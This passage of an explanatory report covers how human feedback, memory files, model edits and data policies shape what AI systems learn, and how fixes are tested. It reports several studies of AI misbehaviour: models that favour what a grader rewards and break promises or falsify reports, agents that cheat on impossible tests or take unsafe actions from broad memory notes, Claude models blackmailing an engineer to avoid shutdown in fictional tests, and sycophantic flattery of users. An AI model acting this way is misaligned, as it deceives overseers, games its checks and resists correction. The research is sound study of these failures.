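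OpenAI believes that adding user ratings to the reward, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. For example, the main reward might give a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 2 points more. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and ratings have 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.7 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

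The company's tests before release didn't stop the update:

- Automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a live test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. The system prompt is the set of instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

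OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behavior even if users seem to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account measures how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two models.

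### When tired people supply the reward

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how approvals from inattentive people could make later training worse. Someone who supervises an agent for hours gets tired and approves plans that merely sound good. If the developer treats those approvals as successes in training, the agent learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. This makes it even easier to approve without checking, so the next round of training starts from worse approvals.

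Some parts of this loop have evidence behind them, but Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the whole loop "potential".

| Step | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People check less carefully over time | Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and programmers report becoming less careful | Measurements of people working on their own projects |
| Developers train on approvals | Cursor trains on users' responses to its agent | Evidence that a company trains on clicks that permit an action |
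| Training changes the style of outputs | Meta's chatbot became more cheerful, and OpenAI thinks ratings contributed to flattery | A similar test with agents' plans |
| The new style weakens checking | Studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that people take fluent text and citations as signs of accuracy | A test on people who supervise agents |
| The loop repeats and gets worse | None | A study that follows several rounds of training |

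A rough calculation shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose the reward is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With the approval rates from Anthropic's data, safe actions average 0.97 and dangerous ones 0.86. If a reassuring summary raised approval of dangerous actions by 11 percentage points, both would get the same average reward. With the fuller approval display that Hossain and colleagues tested, the gap between safe and dangerous actions was 62 points, so a change in style would have to raise approval far more to close it.

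Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences won't necessarily steer models away from outputs that discourage checking, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less skeptical. They would accept approvals as part of the training signal if developers also checked them against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor shows signs of fatigue. They haven't tested this new proposal.

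### Paid raters under strain

Similar problems could affect the paid raters whose comparisons train reward models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend long periods with distressing material may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and put off practical advice. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference is

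p = p₀ + f × δ,

where p₀ is the preference without strain. If a fifth of the ratings are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the comforting answer an advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. With λ at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^1.2, or 3.3.

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. If raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group are slightly correlated (0.1), 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the shift either if they are all under the same strain.

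Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could test the idea:

- Raters prefer comforting answers more as their exposure to distressing material grows.
- Trained models show the pattern most on requests about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones.
- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on emotional requests.
- Affected models offer more comfort relative to advice.
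- When a request is on the borderline between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models refuse less often.

Only companies with records of individual raters can test the first prediction. For outside researchers, the paper proposes giving models 200 requests, 50 in each of four categories, and collecting at least five answers to each. Software would then measure features such as how soon an answer offers comfort. A first trial would compare three stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model. It could show whether the measurements work, but not whether raters' strain caused any differences.

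There is no direct evidence yet that strain has changed ratings in this way. The known cases of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, which some of the same contractors may also do. A company could test this by giving raters the same pairs of answers at the start and end of a shift, in random order.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model might go further than picking up its raters' habits and learn to work out what its grader wants. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by changing what models believed about the grader:

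1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents claiming that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while its leaders want honesty. A second set claimed the reverse.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
3. Both copies promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking the promise.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

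| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that went against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The late version also sided with the grader more often in tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed little. The increase in siding with the grader was less consistent in two of the four main coding tests.

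Training a model to hack its rewards made its beliefs about the grader affect its behavior more. When the choice was between two ways of writing a list in code, these beliefs shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to hack its rewards. In Kimi K2.5, such training raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

These experiments used software to score code, so they don't show that models learn to please human raters in the same way. If models do, they could behave well when they expect a rating and differently when they don't. Developers would then need to check work that the model had no reason to expect anyone to rate.

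### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that training on live use has an advantage over training on simulated tasks. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and will complain if they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat can alert developers to a problem.

Cursor's own examples support this only in part. The reward didn't penalize the broken tool calls or the needless questions, and Cursor noticed the fall in edits because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, and neither reward met it until Cursor changed the reward.

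User ratings helped make the GPT-4o update flattering. Users in the small test seemed to like this version, and their reactions helped persuade OpenAI to release it. Within days of the full release, wider use made it obvious that the flattery was a problem.

Users are best at exposing failures they notice quickly. A programmer sees at once that a program won't start, but may keep code with a security flaw for months, during which it counts as a success. Users even like some failures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude agreed with what the user already believed. Mitchell and colleagues report that users gave favorable ratings to conversations with this kind of potential.

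The insurer would face the same problem if it rewarded its model for satisfied customers. A customer who wrongly receives €900 is unlikely to complain, and the employee who approved the payment may never learn that it was a mistake. The model would receive a good reward for the error unless a specialist happened to check that claim.

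## Where a correction is stored and how far it generalises

Ratings and rewards can change a model's weights, but many corrections made at work don't. Suppose an employee at the insurer asks an AI assistant for the claims paid in the first quarter, and the assistant adds up January to March. The employee replies, "Our fiscal year starts in April," and the assistant adds up April to June. Whether a colleague who asks the same question next week gets the right quarter depends on where the software stores the correction.

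| Place | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Until the conversation ends or the software shortens it | One user | Contradict it or start again |
| Memory or instruction file | Until someone edits the file | Everyone whose assistant loads the file | Delete the line |
| Searchable store of past cases | Until someone removes the case | Users whose requests resemble the case | Delete the case and any copies |
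| Fixed rule or filter | Until someone changes the code | Every request that the rule covers | Switch the rule off |
| Weights | As long as the insurer uses that version or its successors | Every user of that version | Restore the old version, which also loses its other improvements |

### The current conversation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model keeps nothing between calls and has only the text in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. The software therefore sends the earlier messages again with each new one, including the sentence about April. The correction works immediately, but in a new conversation the assistant goes back to January.

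Even within one session, a correction may help only with similar mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that noticed and fixed their own errors. The agents recovered from 56.8% of later errors overall, and from 76.0% of later errors that were the same type as an earlier one. The study found little evidence that fixing one type of error helped with another.

When a conversation gets too long for the context window, the software often replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit the correction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this with 20 project decisions scattered through an 88-turn conversation, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the decisions survived, compared with 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. The model then went back to the usual defaults without warning. The April correction could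 be lost in the same way, and the model would then probably assume that the year starts in January.

*You don't need long context* (2026) suggests keeping every original message in a record that the agent can search. This preserves the correction, but the agent still has to look for it.

### A memory or instruction file

The software can also save the sentence in a text file and add it to the context at the start of every session. Coding agents read instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which developers write for each project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that a typical project's instructions contain 818 words, and that 98.2% of projects with instructions include at least one rule.

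Coding agents often fail to follow the rules in their instruction files, even very simple ones. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without the instruction file, it never added the comment, and with the file, it added the comment to 60% to 68% of functions in the main tests. Neither the file's length, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference.

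Compliance also declined during a session. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to 63% after 15 more functions (4 × 0.944¹⁵, or about 1.7 to 1). The real decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan hadn't planned to look for it, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

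*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four wordings of a similar rule. The table shows the share of sessions in which every new or changed function had the comment.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
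| "If you add or modify a Python function", add it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify" a function without it | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never complied. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that conditional rules are easier to overlook because the agent must first decide whether the condition applies. They tested only one sentence of each kind, so some of the differences may come from their particular wording. Still, the insurer would probably do better with "Start the fiscal year in April" than with "If someone asks about a quarter, start the year in April."

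Results from real projects are similar. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions against code changes that agents had made. The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, so many of these "always" and "never" results rest on very little evidence. The compliance checks were automated, and only 67 of the 94 that the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly.

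Conflicts between entries had no consistent effect. McMillan added a second file with an instruction not to put such comments inside functions, and compliance hardly changed (64.1% with the conflict and 63.7% without). *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a conflict between a rule that called for an extra safeguard against duplicate requests and a rule to do exactly what the task said. Three of the four agents followed the task, but Codex added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

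An outdated file can also lead an agent to disregard better evidence. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents files that described how a project used to work. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the old description, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation led agents to follow the code in about nine out of ten choices.

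### Notes that agents write for themselves

Some assistants write their own memory notes and can record a narrow correction as a broad one. For example, an assistant might record "Our fiscal year starts in April" as "This user's years start in April", then use April as the start of a customer's policy year.

In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and 93% of the resulting memory notes were broader than the instruction. In later high-stakes simulations, two Claude models with such notes took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of runs, compared with less than 1% without any memory. When given the original conversations instead of the notes, the models still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs. More careful notes would therefore solve only part of the problem, because an agent can also apply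 an accurate record too widely.

The same thing happened when agents made notes about updating outdated software tests, which was the right fix in those cases. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of tasks in a benchmark with impossible tests, up from 29%. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected, so the effect depends on the model.

Removing a note can be harder than it looks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had users make doubtful claims in one chat and then ask related questions in another. Agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs if they had saved it, and in 35.6% if they hadn't. The researchers then tried several ways of undoing the damage with one model, MiniMax-M3. In one of the two agent programs they tested, its rate was 36.3% when the later questions were in the same domain as the claim:

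- Taking back the claim in conversation lowered the rate to 33.6%.
- Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3%.
- Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified lowered it to 27.8%.

After two requests to edit the memory, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. An employee who wants to remove the April entry should therefore check the file to confirm that it is gone. Newer models handle such claims better. In the same program, the rate across all tasks was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol, although saving a claim still made reliance on it more likely.

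### A searchable store of past cases

Thousands of corrections won't fit in a file that the assistant loads every time. The insurer can instead save each correction with the request that led to it. When a new request arrives, software searches for similar cases and adds the closest matches to the prompt. A question about "first-quarter premiums" would probably retrieve the April correction, but one about "spending since the start of the year" might not.

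The search also has to leave out cases that look similar but need a different answer. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes an agent that searches a database for people aged "at least 18" but uses the condition "age > 18", which misses everyone who is exactly 18. The system tests the corrected condition, "age >= 18", and saves it with a note on when to use it. Applying this correction to a later request for people "strictly above 18" would cause an error, so a separate selector can return no past cases.

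An agent can retrieve a correction later only if the software saved it properly. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory and then told the agent only that its answers were wrong. The agent recovered from 69% of failed searches, but from only 30% of cases where the needed fact was missing from memory.

Old cases cause trouble when circumstances change and nobody says that an entry is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of such situations correctly. It was right in 92% of the simpler cases when asked directly whether the old information was still true, but in only 30% when the question assumed that it was.

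They also examined LightMem, a searchable memory, with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. For direct questions, the search found the new information 77.5% of the time but ranked the old entry first 88.2% of the time. Even when the search found the new information, 56.1% of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o-mini's overall score was 8.7% without a separate memory and 68.0% with a different memory design that chooses which old entries to retire as soon as new information arrives.

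After a merger, for example, an employee at the insurer might mention that the books will now close on December 31, which implies a fiscal year starting in January. A search for "first quarter" would still find the old sentence about April, and the assistant might keep using it.

### A fixed rule or filter

A programmer can put the correction into code outside the model. One function could convert "first quarter" to April 1 through June 30, and another could reject any quarterly report with different dates. The code runs on every request it covers, however long the conversation gets and whatever the model writes.

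*ContextCov* (2026) automates part of this work by turning sentences from an instruction file into small programs that check an agent's commands and file changes. If a check fails, the agent receives an error message and can try again. When someone edits the instruction file, the software rebuilds only the affected checks. Dhuri put a simpler filter in front of a test service, and it blocked all 11 forbidden requests from agents.

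Fixed rules fail when their wording doesn't match what people meant. A function that looks for "first quarter" would miss "Q1", and would give the wrong dates for a government form that asks for calendar quarters. Automatically translating instructions into code adds other errors. In the checks that Voria and colleagues inspected, the most common mistake was treating an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. The insurer should therefore test a new rule both on requests it should change and on requests it should leave unchanged.

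### The weights and three tests of an edit

The insurer could also build the correction into the model. It can fine-tune on examples of the right answer, or use model editing, which makes a targeted change to the weights to alter what the model says about a particular fact. Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests:

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, or efficacy | Whether the fix holds | "When does our fiscal year start?" now gets the answer "April" |
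| Generalization | Whether the fix carries over to rephrased and related questions | "Which fiscal quarter is November in?" now gets "the third" |
| Locality, or specificity | Whether the fix leaves everything else alone | "When does the calendar year start?" still gets "January" |

Some researchers use "generalization" only for rephrased questions and test related facts separately, as "portability". An edit passes only the first test if the model answers "April" to a rephrased question but still puts November in the fourth quarter. When *SAKE* (2025) edited models' knowledge of sounds one fact after another, most editing methods did worse than random guessing on related facts.

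For models that receive many edits, *KLOD* (2026) also checks whether earlier edits survive and whether the model keeps its general abilities. Catastrophic forgetting can damage both, because the same weights contribute to many different answers. Training on the April example changes the weights to make "April" a more likely answer, but it doesn't correct any harm that change does to an answer about tax law. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing older examples into the new training data, so that training also penalizes mistakes on those.

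Damage can build up quickly when edits are made one at a time. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply by the 50th edit. By the 250th, accuracy with direct preference optimization and one form of fine-tuning had fallen to nearly zero on two models. With the methods that changed the weights directly, recent edits worked much better than early ones, so the models had learned the early facts but later lost them.

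This kind of collapse is avoidable, at least for simple facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that making 10,000 edits together worked well, but making them one after another worked much worse. This favors collecting corrections and training on them in batches. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of general abilities to changes in a few dominant patterns in the weights. Protecting these patterns preserved much more of the models' abilities, even with up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes a separate memory component, and its edits still held after 5,000 facts had been edited.

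### Keeping each lesson in a separate adapter

Another way to limit forgetting is to leave the original weights alone and store each lesson in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can load or remove. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, built an agent that does this. When it fails a task, it works out what went wrong, writes up to 24 training examples and trains an adapter on them, which takes about a minute and a half. On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, this raised its success rate from 38.8% to 55.8%. Putting the same lessons in the context instead gave a success rate 10.3 percentage points lower than using adapters.

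However, the lessons were not permanent. The agent made three attempts at each of 185 tasks it had previously failed. With adapters, it solved 18.9% of them on all three attempts, compared with 9.7% when it retried without them. The agent starts every task with its original weights and loads an adapter only after failing, so the method helps it recover from a repeated mistake but doesn't prevent the first wrong attempt. Loading an adapter for the wrong kind of task made results worse than using none.

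Some lessons carried over to new tasks. Adapters trained on easy GAIA questions raised success on harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, while people can read a text note and use it with a different model.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Training on a wider explanation can help a correction generalise. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models used new facts better after learning them through background stories. For the insurer, such a story might explain that the company chose April to match its parent company's accounts, and that government forms still use calendar quarters.

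Anthropic found something similar when it corrected behavior instead of facts. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
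|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in situations like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasons in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on situations like the tests improved the test results but not those of separate automated audits. This is risky because the tests stop detecting a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

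Models trained on the advice examples also did better in the audits, although these examples looked much less like the tests. In them, the user faces the dilemma, and the model only explains what to do and why. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%.

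In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that examples alone don't always determine which principle a model learns. Two models given the same fine-tuning ended up with different values, depending on which principles their earlier training documents described.

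Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They found that combining principles with examples worked best, so the results aren't evidence against collecting corrections, but they do suggest saving the reason for a correction along with the right answer.

### Testing a fix before release

A fix can work on every case it was meant for and still make the system worse. Suppose the insurer has 50 known failures involving fiscal quarters and 10,000 other test cases that the current version gets right. If a new version fixes all 50 failures but breaks 1% of the other cases, it has 100 failures instead of 50.

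| Test cases | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 known failures | 0 | 50 |
| 10,000 cases that used to work | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,950 |

The new version breaks twice as many cases as it repairs, so accuracy on the full set falls from 99.5% to 99.0%. This drop is easy to overlook, and staff who tested only the known failures would instead see accuracy rise from 0% to 100%.

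A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as

negative flips / cases that the old version got right.

Here the rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. With 50 repairs, the break-even rate is 0.5%. This assumes all cases are equally common and all errors equally costly. If each known failure represents ten times as many real requests as an ordinary test case, the fix prevents 500 errors for every 100 it causes and may be worth releasing.

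The staff can't safely save time by rerunning only the cases that look risky, because no universal signal predicts which answers will break, according to that paper's title. Rerunning a random sample is safer. If 600 randomly chosen cases that used to work all still work, the staff can be about 95% confident that the negative flip rate is below 0.5%.

The insurer could also set a limit in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes research that improves a model while keeping its negative flip rate at zero or below a chosen maximum. The insurer might allow 0.2% overall and none among claims above €5,000. The new version would fail that test. The staff could add some of the 100 broken cases to the training data and try again, as long as they test on fresh cases.

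For a fact as simple as the start of the fiscal year, they could also leave the weights alone and use an instruction file or a date function, which is much easier to undo. That change needs the same test, since the rules file in Dhuri's experiment lowered Codex's score by almost a third even though no weights changed.

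## Legal and contractual limits on learning from corrections

The insurer has so far been free to retrain its own model. Many companies instead rent a language model from a developer and send it requests through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. Suppose the insurer does this, and an employee corrects a letter that wrongly refuses a groundwater claim. Only the developer can change the model's weights, and its contract may forbid it to train on the insurer's data. If the employee fixed the letter in the insurer's own software, the developer doesn't know there was a mistake.

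The insurer can put the policy's definition of "flood" in an instruction file, and some developers let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model. Either method can improve the insurer's letters, but neither changes the developer's general model.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on

All three companies may train on at least some personal conversations. For business customers, the usual default is not to train.

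| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains if the user's setting allows it | Trains while "Keep activity" is on |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training | Not used to improve Claude | No training |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | Work accounts may have different terms |
| API | No training by default | No training by default | Trains on free use but not on paid use |

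Opting out of training at OpenAI applies only to new conversations, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Anthropic's consumer page *Is my data used for model training?* presents training as the user's choice, but ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions* interprets the consumer terms as allowing training until the user switches it off. In December 2024, by contrast, Anthropic didn't train on consumers' data by default, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that help enforce its rules, even if the user hasn't agreed to training.

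Google's consumer terms, set out in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and updated in October 2026, depend on the "Keep activity" setting. In March 2025, Google stated that this setting, then called Gemini Apps Activity, was on by default for adults. If users switch it off, Gemini can't use connected apps such as Google Workspace or carry out tasks in a remote browser. While it is on, human reviewers read some chats and suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps copies of the chats reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

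For developers using Google's Gemini API, the limits depend on whether they pay. The April 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allows Google to use free traffic to improve its products. In its March 2025 terms, Google promised not to use prompts or responses from paid traffic that way.

### What a thumbs-down sends

A rating can override these defaults. If a Gemini user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback, Google also collects the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, and may train on them. When a user sends feedback to Anthropic, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity.

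Anthropic applies the same rule to businesses. The commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company doesn't train on business customers' data by default but may train on conversations that their staff rate. An employee who clicks "thumbs down" on the groundwater letter could therefore send a customer's name and claim to Anthropic. The owner of a business account can prevent this by disabling the rating buttons, but employees then can't use them to report mistakes.

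Feedback sharing is off by default in OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that only an organisation's owner can enable it. Owners can separately share all API traffic, and some receive up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones in return. Enterprise customers and those whose contracts prevent OpenAI from retaining data can't share their traffic. An organisation that shares data must confirm that it has the necessary permissions, so an insurer, for example, would first have to establish whether it may pass on its customers' claims.

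### When only some users consent

People who allow training on their conversations may use a model differently from people who don't. For example, professionals might ask harder questions than other users but rarely allow training because of their duties of confidentiality.

| Users | Conversations | Share allowing training | Available for training | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
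| Casual | 80,000 | 70% | 56,000 | 4% |
| Professional | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 14% |
| All | 100,000 | 58% | 58,000 | 6% |

Professionals receive 47% of the wrong answers but supply only 11% of the wrong answers that the developer can learn from. The developer also underestimates the error rate, because only 4.3% of the available answers are wrong. The gap follows from

error rate among consenting users − error rate among all users = Cov(consent, error) / share who consent.

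Here Cov is the covariance, which is negative if people who consent tend to receive fewer wrong answers. In the example it is −0.0096, and dividing by 0.58 gives −1.7 percentage points.

The developer could weight the conversations as in an audit, counting each professional one ten times and each casual one 1.43 times. This works if the professionals who consent resemble those who refuse, but that assumption fails when a lawyer shares routine letters and withholds difficult cases. The gaps in the data resemble those in the insurer's selective labels, except that here the users decide which cases are missing.

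Ratings only partly replace the data lost when users opt out of training. Someone who opts out but clicks "thumbs down" once a month contributes only conversations they disliked. OpenAI's free tokens for sharing data probably attract organisations that care more about cost than confidentiality. The companies' terms show who may be missing from the data, but not how much their needs differ from those of other users.

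A company can help a developer without sharing its records. An insurer, for example, could test the developer's model on its own claims and report that the model wrongly refuses most groundwater claims. It could also invent a claim that shows the error and contains nothing about a real customer.

### Why approved medical software usually stays fixed

A manufacturer that is allowed to use hospitals' corrections may still need permission to change its product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that finds signs of disease in scans. Test results apply only to the version tested, so manufacturers often sell a model with fixed weights. Doctors may therefore correct the same mistake many times before a new version arrives.

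The FDA has three main routes to market. A 510(k) submission is for a device similar to one already on sale, a De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, without an exception, a manufacturer would need a new submission for each significant change.

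A predetermined change control plan provides that exception. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that such plans may be especially useful for AI devices designed to evolve. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), it covers all three routes and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

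Vecchione summarises the three parts of a plan in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*. The examples below are for hypothetical software that detects bleeding in brain scans.

| Part | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain up to twice a year on new scans of adults, to find more small bleeds |
| Method for developing, testing and releasing them | Have two specialists label each new scan; release a version only if it reliably finds more than 90% of bleeds in scans kept out of training |
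| Assessment of their effects | Check whether extra false alarms would delay urgent cases, and set a limit on them |

Suppose "reliably" means that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 90%, and a new version finds 92% of bleeds in the test. If the test contains 1,000 scans with bleeds, the interval starts at about 90.3% and the manufacturer can release the version. If it contains only 300, the interval starts at about 88.9% and the manufacturer can't. The manufacturer therefore needs many reliably labeled scans for testing as well as for training.

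A plan covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If doctors' corrections show that the software could be adapted for children, a plan for scans of adults wouldn't cover that change. A plan also doesn't give the manufacturer the right to use a hospital's scans, so the manufacturer still needs a legal basis for collecting them.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. The insurer's model for property claims would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

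Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require anyone to train the model on overseers' decisions. A bank could comply even if an employee had to reverse the same kind of wrong credit refusal every day.

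The Act also calls for overseers to have competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that nobody says exactly how companies should achieve this or who the overseer should be. As an example of human review going wrong, McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it. Grades produced this way could enter a training set as human judgments.

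### Feedback loops and monitoring after sale

Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The insurer's "confirmed" groundwater refusals could start such a loop, and random audits would be one safeguard.

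It is less clear how this rule applies to a model whose weights stay fixed until the provider releases a retrained version. The same loop can form over several releases, but the rule's wording fits continuous learning better. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions, which include this rule.

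Article 43 contains a European counterpart to the FDA's plans. If the provider of a system that keeps learning specifies changes in advance and documents them for the initial assessment, those changes don't count as a substantial modification and don't require a new assessment.

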